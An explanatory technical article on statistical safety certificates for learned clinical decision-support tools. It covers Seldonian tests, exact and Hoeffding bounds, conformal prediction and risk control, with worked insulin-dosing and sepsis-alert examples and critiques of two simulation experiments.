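# High-probability safety guarantees for learned clinical decision support: what is measured, who is covered, and what drift does

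## What a high-probability safety guarantee says

A clinical decision-support tool is software that recommends, predicts or warns while a clinician or patient makes the decision. Many of these tools now learn their rule from patient records, and people can seldom tell from reading a learned rule how often it will do harm. A high-probability safety guarantee puts a statistical upper limit on that frequency. The developer defines the harm with a measurable condition, called the safety constraint, and tests the finished tool on cases that were not used to build it. If the results are good enough, the developer releases the tool with a certificate, for example that with probability at least 95% it breaks the constraint in at most 5% of cases.

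High-probability guarantees are older than machine learning. In the 1940s, statisticians developed tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability (for example, 90% of future cases with probability 99%). *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended tolerance regions to the output of any predictive model and to many kinds of error. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gave the guarantee a general form for learning algorithms and tested it on an insulin calculator.

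### An insulin calculator and a sepsis alert

A person with type 1 diabetes makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and has to inject some before each meal. A mealtime calculator takes in a glucose reading, a target level and an estimate of the carbohydrate in the meal, and puts out a dose. Thomas and colleagues give the standard formula:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

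The correction factor (CF) is the drop in glucose that one unit of insulin causes, and the carbohydrate ratio (CR) is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Both differ from person to person. For a glucose reading of 180 mg/dL, a target of 120 and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the dose is 10.8 units with CR at 10 and CF at 12.5, and 13.1 units with CR at 8.5 and CF at 10. In Thomas and colleagues' simulation of one virtual adult, the first settings were near ideal and the second often drove glucose too low. A learned calculator adjusts CR and CF, or the dose itself, using the person's own records.

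Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes harm slowly. Too much causes hypoglycemia, which *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) defines as glucose below 70 mg/dL and treats as the safety-critical constraint. Severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality, according to a study that Thomas and colleagues cite. Unrestricted trial and error is therefore unacceptable. In the simulations of *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022), one of the algorithms compared tried doses that would have killed a real patient.

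Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. A sepsis alert computes a risk score from the hospital record (heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, laboratory results, age) and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. It can do harm by missing a patient who then gets treatment too late, or by raising so many false alarms that staff stop looking at them. A constraint on missed cases must apply to the patients who develop sepsis, not to all admitted patients. If only 4% of admitted patients develop sepsis, an alert that never fires would meet the constraint "The alert misses sepsis in at most 5% of admitted patients."

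### The certificate

Thomas and colleagues write the certificate as

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, which counts as random because a different month or a different set of volunteers would have produced different data. The letter a stands for the whole procedure that turns data into a decision, including the safety test, and a(D) is the tool that comes out. The function g measures a tool's harm, and a tool is unsafe if its g is above zero. Nobody knows the value of g for a given tool, because it depends on all the patients the tool will ever be used on, so the procedure has to estimate it. Pr is a probability over the possible datasets, and δ (delta), the failure probability, is the highest probability of letting an unsafe tool through that the user will accept.

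The violation limit ε (epsilon) sits inside g. A violation is a case in which the harm occurs, and a cap on the violation rate becomes

g(tool) = (violation rate of the tool) − ε

Thomas and colleagues mention this version in a footnote, but their insulin experiment uses a relative constraint, in which g is the amount of hypoglycemia under the new settings minus the amount under the old. A relative constraint allows the faults of the old treatment to continue. Someone whose glucose runs low on one day in five may receive a certified calculator and still have low glucose that often. Notation varies between papers. Bates and colleagues write α for the limit, while *SMC-ES* (2026), on control policies, keeps ε and δ but also counts a policy's run as a failure if its reward falls below a declared minimum.

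The procedure may also refuse to return anything, in which case the old treatment stays in place. The definition works only if a refusal counts as safe. (The 2017 text prints this inequality backwards, evidently by mistake, since it goes on to say that an algorithm that always refuses satisfies the definition.) A certificate therefore limits only one kind of mistake, and it doesn't limit how many good tools the test rejects.

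### Epsilon, delta and a hundred approval studies

Epsilon is a rate among cases, while delta is the chance that the test data were misleading. Thomas and colleagues explain that how often a tool does harm is a property of the tool, whatever data anyone has collected. A particular tool either meets the limit or fails it, so the probability that it is safe is 0 or 1. A probability of 5% can instead describe the chance that the procedure, given random data, returns an unsafe tool. UMass' *AI Safety*, the public account of the same work, is less precise. It describes a guarantee that "the probability that they produce undesirable behavior" stays below a number the user picks. That number is delta, but a patient could easily mistake it for the risk at the next meal.

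Suppose a calculator actually causes a low reading after 7% of meals, the limit is 5%, and δ is 5%. If a hospital ran the approval study 100 times on the same calculator, each time with a fresh random sample, at most about 5 of the studies would lead to approval, because their samples happened to make the calculator look safe. The rest would lead to rejection. The 95% refers only to how often repeated studies avoid approving a calculator that exceeds the limit. If the true rate were 3%, every approval would be correct, however many of the 100 studies led to one.

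Thomas and colleagues could run such repetitions because their patient was simulated. With δ set at 5%, their algorithm never returned settings that increased hypoglycemia by their measure in 200 trials, whereas a similar search without the constraint often did.

Even when each tool is tested at 95% confidence, more than 5% of approved tools can be unsafe. Suppose developers submit 100 different tools, of which 90 exceed the safety limit and 10 do not. The test may approve 4 or 5 of the 90 unsafe tools. If it also approves half of the 10 safe tools, close to half of the tools on the market are unsafe, even though every certificate was computed correctly.

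An individual patient can conclude even less from the certificate. She cannot tell whether her hospital's study was one of the few that, by chance, certified a system that exceeds the limit. Even if it was not, a limit of 5% of meals allows about 55 low readings a year at three meals a day, while a limit of 5% of days allows about 18 bad days, so the unit matters as much as the percentage. A 5% limit over all meals is also met whether every patient goes low after one meal in twenty or one patient in twenty goes low after every meal.

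### Rates, scores and single cases

A rate is the average score when each harmful case scores 1 and each harmless case scores 0, so a bound on a rate is a special case of a bound on an average score. Bates and colleagues allow other scores. In their example of reading brain scans, omitting a stroke that is present scores 100 and omitting a correct "normal" scores 0.1, so one omitted stroke counts as much as a thousand omitted normals.

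Weights like these account for severity but make the resulting number harder to interpret, as the insulin experiment shows. Thomas and colleagues describe their constraint as one on the prevalence of hypoglycemia, but the score behind it starts at about 108 mg/dL and grows with the square of the shortfall. A single reading of 40 mg/dL adds 2.86 points, while three readings of 69 add 2.83 together. Settings that replaced the one reading of 40 with three of 69 would therefore satisfy the constraint, even though they tripled the number of readings below 70. A clinician might well welcome that change, but a reader told that the method "does not increase the frequency of low blood sugar" would not expect it.

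No sample can support a guarantee about every case, because a low reading could still follow a thousand meals without one. UMass points out that an algorithm required to be certain could never act. Guarantees about every case come from how the algorithm is built. Thomas and colleagues restricted theirs to the range of CR and CF that the diabetes specialist had approved, and that restriction holds at every meal without any statistics. It covers only the settings, so the patient's glucose can still fall too low.

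### Guarantees that hold only on average

Much recent work offers a weaker guarantee that looks almost the same. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single guess with a set of possible outcomes, and uses a batch of held-out cases, the calibration data, to decide how large the sets must be. The sets then contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, taken over the calibration data and the new case together. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this from missed outcomes to any bounded loss that shrinks as the sets grow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to decisions. The user sets a tolerable violation rate, and the method calculates how far a new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe.

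Write R(D) for the true violation rate of the tool that comes out of dataset D. The two guarantees are

on average: E[ R(D) ] ≤ ε

with high probability: Pr( R(D) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The on-average version allows bad calibration datasets as long as good ones make up for them. *TRAQ* (2023), which sets out both formulas for question-answering systems, warns that this version may fail for the particular calibration set used. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, for the simplest conformal method, the share of future cases whose prediction sets contain the right answer follows a Beta distribution over calibration datasets. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, that share averages exactly 95%, but it falls below 95% for about 44% of datasets and below 93% for about 17%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they outlined gut polyps in images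 with a 10% limit on the missed share of each polyp. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87%, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the values were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though part of the spread is noise from the 781 images used for checking.

A high-probability guarantee and a guarantee on the average violation rate each imply a weak version of the other. If ε and δ are both 5%, the average violation rate is at most 9.75%. This worst case occurs when the rate is 5% in 95% of datasets and 100% in the rest. Conversely, a developer who knows only the average would have to keep it at or below 0.25% to claim that the violation rate is at most 5% with 95% probability.

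Whether an average or a high-probability guarantee is more suitable depends on who is relying on it. An average guarantee can be enough for a company that calibrates its alert separately at several hundred hospitals and is responsible for the total. A single hospital calibrates once and then uses the result for a year. Like the analyst in *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026), it has one dataset and would prefer a statement about the data actually observed. The high-probability guarantee comes closer to that, although its 95% still describes the calibration procedure rather than the hospital's own dataset.

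### What the cases have to be like

These guarantees hold only if the data meet certain conditions. Bates and colleagues require independent cases from a single distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues require only exchangeable cases, which means that their order carries no information, so nobody could tell past cases from future ones if they were shuffled together. Medical data fit neither condition well, for example when many cases come from the same person. A thousand meals from ten people give much less information about the next person than one meal from each of a thousand people.

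Someone also has to record the outcome correctly. *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* takes the values for both the benefit and the constraint from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body, so a low glucose episode that the monitor misses isn't counted as a violation. Sepsis is harder to record because no instrument registers its onset. A hospital that relies on diagnosis codes will score its sepsis alert against those codes, including any errors in them.

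Finally, the test cases must resemble the cases to come. Bates and colleagues allow the data used to build the model to come from anywhere, as long as the calibration data and the future cases share a distribution. Prinster and colleagues state their version of this condition in a footnote, which requires the environment to be stationary. Patient drift, a change over time in the patients or their care, breaks this condition, and the way people use the tool can break it too. The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that patients always follow the advice, apart from random errors of about 1% in the insulin and 10% in the size of the meal. Real patients skip doses and guess at carbohydrates, so a violation rate measured on the simulated patients describes a different population. Where the test data come from patients on another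 treatment, there must also be overlap, which means that past clinicians must sometimes have given similar patients the treatment the tool now recommends.

### The meanings of "coverage"

Papers on these guarantees use the word "coverage" for several unrelated quantities. A more specific name for each prevents mistakes.

| Name | What it measures | Example from a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | Share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true outcome | The set "sepsis within 12 hours" proves right |
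| Answer rate | Share of cases in which the tool does not abstain, that is, hand the case to a clinician | The alert scores 80 patients in 100 |
| Sensor coverage | Which patients, moments and quantities the instruments record, and how accurately | Nobody measures blood pressure between midnight and six |
| Feature coverage | How far the recorded inputs include what determines the patient's risk | The inputs leave out a drug that weakens immunity |

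A high value on one measure is no evidence about the others. An alert that answers "sepsis or no sepsis" for every patient has perfect set coverage and a perfect answer rate, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, distinguishes three kinds of set coverage: the average over all calibration datasets and patients, the coverage for one calibration dataset, and the coverage for patients with one particular set of inputs. The third matters most to an individual patient, but mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee it from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. Colombo instead derives a lower bound that holds for most patients. If the sets are right 95% of the time on average, then for at least 90% of patients they are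 right at least half the time. Without further assumptions, no stronger bound follows from the average, because sets that are right half the time for one patient in ten and always right for the other nine also average 95%.

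## How a safety test computes the bound

Thomas and colleagues (*Science*, 2019) call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the certificate's inequality. Their framework doesn't specify how an algorithm should do this, but many Seldonian algorithms split the data, choose a candidate tool on one part and test it on the other. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues used the same design to train language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).

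### From constraint to verdict

The user starts by turning the constraint into a score for each recorded case, such as 1 for a day with low glucose and 0 for any other day. The user needs to recognize harm in a record but doesn't need to know which settings cause it. The user also chooses ε and δ. Some tools need more than one constraint. For example, a hospital may want to limit both the sepsis cases its alert misses and the false alarms it raises. Each constraint then has its own δ, and the chance that at least one fails can be as high as the sum of the δs. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that both constraints hold can set each δ to 2.5%.

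Next the algorithm splits the data into one part for choosing a tool and another for testing it. Thomas and colleagues used 20% for choosing and 80% for testing when fitting a line to data. The developer can fit, compare and discard models freely on the first part. The algorithm looks for the best-performing tool among those predicted to pass the test. A tool that does well on the first part will usually do somewhat worse on the second, so the general version of the algorithm doubles the safety margin when it predicts the test result. Chittepu and colleagues likewise train their models under a deliberately pessimistic constraint. A bad choice at this stage makes rejection more likely, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

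The test uses the second part of the data to compute an upper bound on the candidate's violation rate. If the bound is at or below ε, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". That result can mean that the tool is unsafe, that there is too little data to tell, or that the user has asked for something impossible, such as an alert that almost never misses and almost never gives a false alarm.

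Suppose a hospital has records of 500 past patients with sepsis. It uses 200 of them to set the alert's threshold and 300 to test it, with ε and δ both at 5%. If the alert misses 8 of the 300, the upper bound is 4.8% and the alert passes. If it misses 9, the bound is 5.2% and the alert fails, although it missed only 3% of the test patients.

### Why the selection data cannot be the test data

The bound accounts for chance variation in the test data, assuming that this variation is unrelated to which tool is being tested. Choosing a tool by its results on those data breaks that assumption. If 20 alerts each miss slightly more than 5% of sepsis cases, each has just under a 5% chance of passing on a given batch of patients. If the developer tries all 20 on one batch and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one unsafe alert passes is about 64% when their errors are unrelated, and could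 in principle be close to 100% for some patterns of related errors. Thomas and colleagues give the general upper limit on this chance as δ times the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. A learning algorithm may compare millions of candidates, so the limit is always 1 on the data it learned from.

The problem arose during selection in the insulin-dosing tutorial *Example*, from the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building such algorithms. The tutorial searches for a better range of CR and CF within a larger starting range. When the search could also choose the size of the new range, it shrank the range until it contained only a few recorded days, presumably days that happened to have gone well. Penalties for small ranges didn't fully solve this, so the developers fixed the new range's area at one third of the original.

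Instead of splitting the data, a developer who can list the candidates in advance can test all of them on all the data and divide δ by their number. Statisticians call this a union bound. Certifying one candidate at a 5% limit takes at least 59 cases, while certifying any of 27 candidates takes at least 123, about twice as many. The list must be fixed before testing. A developer who adjusts a rejected tool and retests it on the same data has added a candidate that wasn't on the list, and repeated tests on new data need their own correction.

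### Bounds that hold at every sample size

When each case either is or isn't a violation, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound. The simplest case is a test with no violations at all. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing n independent cases without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to δ:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the true violation rate were higher than the bound, the probability of a test with no violations would be below δ. When δ is 5%, the bound is about 3/n, where n is the number of cases tested, so 100 cases with no violations support a bound of about 3%. When there are violations, the bound is computed in the same way from the probability of seeing that many or fewer. Certifying a 5% limit at this δ takes 59 cases if there are no violations, 93 if there is one, and 124 if there are two.

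Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues use for their strictly Seldonian algorithm, works for any score with a known range, not only for zeros and ones:

upper bound = average score + b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here b is the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. The inequality assumes nothing else about how the scores are distributed, so the margin has to be wide enough for the worst distribution with that range. This makes the bound much looser than necessary when violations are rare. After 1,000 cases without a violation, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.9%, while the exact bound is 0.3%. The guarantee holds for both, but the exact bound is tighter because it uses more of the evidence.

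| Violation limit (δ = 5%) | Clean cases needed, exact bound | Clean cases needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

A stricter limit increases the number of cases needed far more than higher confidence does. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the first figure in the table only from 59 to 90. The table counts only cases to which the constraint applies. If 4% of admitted patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 1,475 admissions to find 59 patients on whom the alert could fail, and about 75,000 to find 2,995.

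These are minimum sizes, and a good tool will often fail a test that small. An alert with a true miss rate of 3% is well within a 5% limit, yet it has only a 17% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. With 1,000 cases, the exact test allows up to 38 misses, and the same alert passes about 94% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality would allow only 11, and the alert would almost never pass. The choice of formula can therefore affect whether a hospital gets a useful tool, even though both formulas limit the chance of approving an unsafe one to at most δ.

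### Student's t and other approximations

For scores that are not zeros and ones, Thomas and colleagues often use Student's t-test instead:

upper bound = average score + t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the observed scores and t is a number from a table, about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 5%. This margin depends on how much the scores vary in the sample, which is usually far less than their possible range. In a made-up hiring example, Thomas and colleagues limited the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 500,000 data points before it approved a solution more often than not, and the version with Student's t needed about 1,500. Neither exceeded the allowed error rate in 2,000 trials.

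The t bound, however, no longer guarantees the 95%. Chittepu and colleagues point out that it is exact only if the average follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which is usually close to true for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such approximate bounds quasi-Seldonian and ask their designers to state the assumptions openly. They defend these algorithms by noting that the t-test is common in high-risk medical research.

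The approximation is least reliable when harms are rare and samples are small. After ten days without a violation, every observed score is zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the t bound is 0% for any δ. The exact bound is 26%. A calculator that causes a low on 7% of days has a 48% chance of ten clean days, so a t-test on ten days would approve it against a 5% limit almost half the time, rather than the intended one time in twenty. The same problem can occur with continuous scores. If one day in 200 brings a disastrous reading, about 61% of 100-day samples contain no such day, and the margin computed from those samples does not account for it. A developer who can write the constraint as a yes-or-no event has little reason to accept this risk, because the exact bound is easy to compute.

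### The 2017 insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on virtual adult number 3 in a commercial type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The virtual patient ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Each day the simulation randomly drew CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. These ranges represented a specialist's first guess and included both near-ideal and dangerous settings.

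This experiment used a union bound instead of splitting the data. The algorithm chose among 27 smaller ranges that the researchers had fixed in advance, each covering a quarter of the original area. It divided the δ of 5% into 28 equal shares, one for each candidate range and one for the old treatment, whose score it also had to estimate from the records. It evaluated every candidate on the days already recorded, using importance weighting to correct for the data having come from the old treatment. It used t bounds, so it was quasi-Seldonian. Among the candidates that passed, it returned the one with the best predicted control of both high and low glucose.

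The comparison algorithm used the same records and the same 27 candidates but had no constraint, so it always returned the range with the best predicted score. It needed about 75 days of data before that range increased hypoglycemia in fewer than 5% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm caused no increase in any of the 200 trials. It approved a few changes after one month of data, frequently approved them after 100 to 150 days, and almost always did after six months. The guarantee therefore delayed changes for this virtual patient by one to three months, which seems modest given that clinic visits to adjust the settings are usually three to six months apart.

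The algorithm's perfect record depended partly on a second simulated patient, who responded to insulin in a similar but not identical way. The algorithm used this patient to reduce the noise in its estimates. Without it, the algorithm sometimes approved ranges that increased hypoglycemia, though in well under 5% of trials. A real clinic would need a comparable model of its patient to get the better result.

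### The Seldonian Toolkit experiment

The Seldonian Toolkit example follows the split design. It uses simglucose, an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of the approved simulator. The virtual patient, adult number 8, had up to three main meals a day and sometimes snacks, and the simulator recorded glucose every three minutes. The starting range was 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. The algorithm could place its smaller square anywhere inside that range, so there was no fixed list of candidates and the data had to be split. The full dataset had 2,500 simulated days, half for choosing and half for the test, with δ at 5%. The developers repeated the experiment 100 times at each of ten dataset sizes and checked every result on 2,000 new simulated days.

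The algorithm first approved new settings with about 15 days of data, but it didn't approve them every time until it had about 1,000 days. None of the approved settings violated the constraint. A version without the constraint violated it even with as much as 100 days of data. A thousand days is almost three years of data from one person, so a patient who relied on this procedure might wait a long time for new settings.

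The early approvals are suspect. With 15 days of data, the test has only seven or eight, of which two or three on average have settings inside the new square. The label "qsa" in the code evidently stands for a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, which would mean the bound is approximate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without approximation, but it needs far more data. A day's score can range from 0 down to about −29, and the constraint required an average of at least −5.4, so even perfect scores could not pass the test with fewer than 44 test days, or 88 days of data in all. The 15-day approvals turned out to be safe because of this particular virtual patient, not because of the guarantee.

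### What the two simulations can support

The exact bound can be applied to the experiments themselves. If there are no violations in 200 trials, we can be 95% confident that the procedure fails in at most 1.5% of repetitions, or 3.0% if there are none in 100 trials. Both are below the promised 5%, but every repetition used the same virtual person. If we count patients rather than trials, each experiment has a sample of one, and the formula gives an upper bound of 95% for one patient without a violation, which is almost no information.

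The choice of patient also favoured success. Simglucose has thirty virtual patients, and the Toolkit's developers report that for many of them, glucose left the physically possible range within hours at every reasonable setting. They picked adult number 8 because this patient's glucose was less volatile. They say the approach also works for the other patients, but show no results for them. Thomas and colleagues made a narrower claim, using one patient to show that a safe improvement from a realistic amount of data was possible, which a single example is enough to show.

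A simulated patient also lacks several things that make real dosing hard. The Toolkit's developers warn that their simulator is imperfect and that its results may not be realistic. The simulated patient responds to insulin by the same rules on day 1 and day 2,500, whereas a real patient's response changes over the years, and these tests have no way to allow for that. Simulation also made it possible to set the limit of −5.4 by averaging the old settings' score over 5,000 extra days, almost 14 years. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm had to estimate the old treatment's score from the same few months of records, which widened its margin.

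The constraint in both experiments limited an average score, not the number of dangerous episodes. The Toolkit's score grows with the fifth power of the distance below 108 mg/dL, while the 2017 score used the square. (The formula printed in the tutorial omits the power, but the code includes it, and no score could get close to −5.4 without it.) One reading of 40 therefore counts as much as 16 readings of 69 in the Toolkit's score, compared with three in the 2017 score. Because the score is an average, new settings can still offset a few severe lows by preventing many mild ones.

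The limit was also lenient. A patient who spent four and a half hours of every day at 36 mg/dL and had no other lows would average −5.4. Part of this score may not come from low glucose, because when a simulated day ran above 350 mg/dL, the program stopped it and gave all the remaining hours the worst possible score for hypoglycemia. New settings could in principle pass by preventing very high readings while causing more low ones.

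A direct limit on severe episodes would avoid these problems but would need far more data. To show with 95% confidence that severe lows occur on at most one day in 1,000, a single patient would have to record 2,995 days without one. That is more than eight years, too long to wait before giving the patient a calculator. For rare and severe harms, developers have to pool data from many patients, or constrain milder events instead and hope that severe ones follow the same pattern.

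### Limiting the change instead of judging it

A pass-or-fail test rejects a new rule that is good but goes slightly too far, so the patient stays on the old treatment even if the data support part of the change. Conformal policy control, which Prinster and colleagues introduced in March 2026, instead calculates how much of the change the data support. It applies to rules that choose actions at random with known probabilities, and it starts from an old rule whose violation rate is already within the limit.

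The method caps the ratio of the new rule's probability of choosing an action to the old rule's. In an invented example, both rules choose among three doses for a meal, and the chance of a low reading rises with the dose.

| Dose | Chance of a low | Old rule | New rule | New rule, cap of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 2% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| 9 units | 4% | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| 10 units | 12% | 10% | 60% | 19% |
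| Overall rate of lows | | 3.6% | 8.6% | 5.0% |

The probabilities in the last column come from capping each of the new rule's probabilities at 0.75 times the old rule's, which leaves 10%, 22.5% and 7.5%, and then scaling these up to total 100%. A very small multiplier reproduces the old rule, and a very large one reproduces the new rule. With a violation limit of 5%, a pass-or-fail test of the full new rule should reject it, while conformal policy control could move as far toward the new rule as the last column if the true risks were known.

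The test estimates the violation rate for each cap from cases treated under earlier rules, reweighted to match the capped rule. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome. It then raises the cap step by step from the safest value and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit. If even the smallest cap fails, the old rule stays in place.

Many caps go through the same calibration data, which looks like the mistake that splitting is meant to prevent. Prinster and colleagues deal with it by fixing the order of the search and adding a term to the guarantee:

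expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × instability

Here α is the limit, B is the worst possible loss, and the instability is the average relative change in the chosen cap when someone swaps one calibration case for another. If α is 5%, B is 1 and a swap moves the cap by 2% on average, the guaranteed rate is 6.9%. The proof also assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute in practice, so the method approximates them.

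The guarantee holds on average over calibration datasets, with no δ, so it is easier to satisfy. With equal weights, 19 clean cases would be enough for a 5% limit, compared with 59 for the exact high-probability test. In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments, a related method removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained more true claims than Learn Then Test, which must be more cautious because it gives a high-probability guarantee.

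None of their experiments involved a treatment. In a task of choosing training data under artificial constraints, conformal policy control kept violations near a limit of 20%. In a simulated task of designing biological sequences, over 80% of proposals were infeasible without the method. Mild limits, above 60%, slightly improved the results by avoiding wasted attempts. An insulin calculator would need a limit at least ten times stricter, and nobody has shown how much change the method would still permit at that level.

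If the old rule is a standard calculator, it always recommends the same dose for given inputs. Its probability for any other dose is zero, so no finite cap allows the new rule to choose one. The method needs an old treatment with some deliberate variation, like the random daily settings in the two insulin simulations. Where that variation exists, a developer can choose the cap with conformal policy control, then run a pass-or-fail test of the capped rule on fresh cases to get a high-probability certificate.

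## Guarantees for tools that predict, warn or abstain

A sepsis alert classifies patients but does not choose their treatment. Developers can usually make such a tool safer by moving a threshold so that it warns about more patients, lists more possible diagnoses or refers more cases to a clinician. Conformal methods use held-out cases to set this threshold, whereas the safety tests described so far pass or fail a finished tool.

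### Setting the threshold

Split conformal prediction starts with a trained model and a set of calibration patients whose outcomes are known. Suppose the model gives every patient a probability for each of three labels: sepsis, infection without sepsis, and no infection. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Score each calibration patient by how badly the true label fits, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
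2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate.
3. For a new patient, output every label whose score is at or below that value.

With 19 calibration patients and α at 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.80, the tool outputs every label with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 25% for sepsis, 60% for infection without sepsis and 15% for no infection gets the first two labels. A patient with 92% for no infection gets only that label.

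If the 19 calibration patients and the new one are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being at or below the 18th calibration score. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

The "n + 1" corrects for the new patient's own place in the order. With 20 calibration patients and a 95% target, the corrected position is the 20th score, and the sets include the correct label 95.2% of the time. Without the correction, a developer might take the 19th score, since 19 is 95% of 20, but the sets would then include the correct label only 19 times in 21, or 90.5%. With 18 patients or fewer, no score is high enough for a 95% target, and the tool has to output every label.

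With 19 calibration patients and α at 5%, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, so one unusual patient can determine it. The 95% coverage is only an average over calibration batches. For a high-probability guarantee, a developer can instead use the largest score among 59 patients, the same number as in the exact test with no violations. Then, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of future prediction sets will contain the true answer.

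### Reading one observed result

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) applies split conformal prediction to microscope images of nine types of blood cell. On 3,205 test images, the prediction sets contained the correct type 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% of the time, against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. Mehmood and colleagues call these slight shortfalls.

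A shortfall of 0.8 points could be due to chance, so it does not show that the method failed. If all the images were independent, chance in the test set would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. The threshold also varies by chance because it comes from 1,282 calibration images, and this variation has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The combined standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so 94.2% is unremarkable, though it would look suspiciously low if only the test set varied.

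The images aren't independent, however, because cells from one person share a disease, and often a slide and a batch of stain. The calibration images came from about 6 patients and the test images from 16, so the real uncertainty is probably much larger. The true figure could be 95% or several points lower, and an observed 96% would have been equally weak evidence that the method works for new patients. For a statement about the next patient as a whole, the counting argument can't support more than 6 in 7, or 86%, with only six calibration patients.

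The classifier's top choice was right for about 99% of the test images, more often than the sets contained the correct label. If the score is based on the model's probabilities, as in the sepsis example, every non-empty set includes the top choice, so at least about 5% of the images must have received an empty set. An empty set means that no label fits well enough, and in practice the tool has abstained.

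### Limiting missed sepsis

Set coverage gives every wrong set equal weight, but a hospital may care most about missed sepsis. The hospital can calibrate the alert on patients who developed sepsis and count how many the alert would have missed at each threshold. For example, it might have 99 such patients and a 5% limit on missed cases.

Conformal risk control raises the threshold as long as

(misses + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 5%

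and so allows four misses. The added 1 is an imaginary miss, as in conformal policy control, and the guarantee again holds only on average.

Risk-controlling prediction sets, introduced by Bates and colleagues, replace this estimate with an upper confidence bound. This gives the hospital a high-probability guarantee, but with the exact bound and δ at 5%, it can accept only one miss among the 99. The threshold is therefore lower, which probably means more false alarms.

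The hospital may try many thresholds without dividing δ among them, because the miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. The search starts at the lowest, most cautious threshold and moves up, stopping before the first one that fails the test. It can end at an unsafe threshold only if the lowest unsafe one passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ.

This shortcut doesn't work when harm can either rise or fall along the search, or when the tool has several settings. Learn Then Test covers those cases. It treats every combination of settings as unsafe until there is statistical evidence otherwise. In one version, the developer fixes the order of the combinations before seeing the calibration results, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the combinations that passed are within the limit, so the developer can choose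 any of them.

### What abstention buys and what it costs

Suppose an alert classifies 1,000 patients and gets 50 wrong. The developer lets it abstain on the 200 patients with the least certain scores, who include 30 of the 50 errors. The answer rate falls to 80%, and the error rate among the 800 answers falls from 5% to 2.5%. Clinicians now have 200 more patients to assess, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, although the alert would have classified 170 of them correctly.

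The same 20 errors are 2% of all 1,000 patients. A developer can always meet a limit on errors as a share of all patients by making the tool abstain more often. A limit on errors as a share of answers is more useful to a clinician who has just received an answer. Neither limit covers what happens to patients when the tool abstains.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, measured how steep the trade-off can be. Their policy, CERTA, uses a compressed language model to accept or reject pieces of information extracted from patient records, and refers borderline cases to the full-size model. They evaluated eleven models on 2,500 decisions from 2,484 patients, half for calibration and half for testing. CERTA counts an error when the compressed model disagrees with the full-size one. It counts no error if both are wrong, so its certificate does not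 cover clinical correctness.

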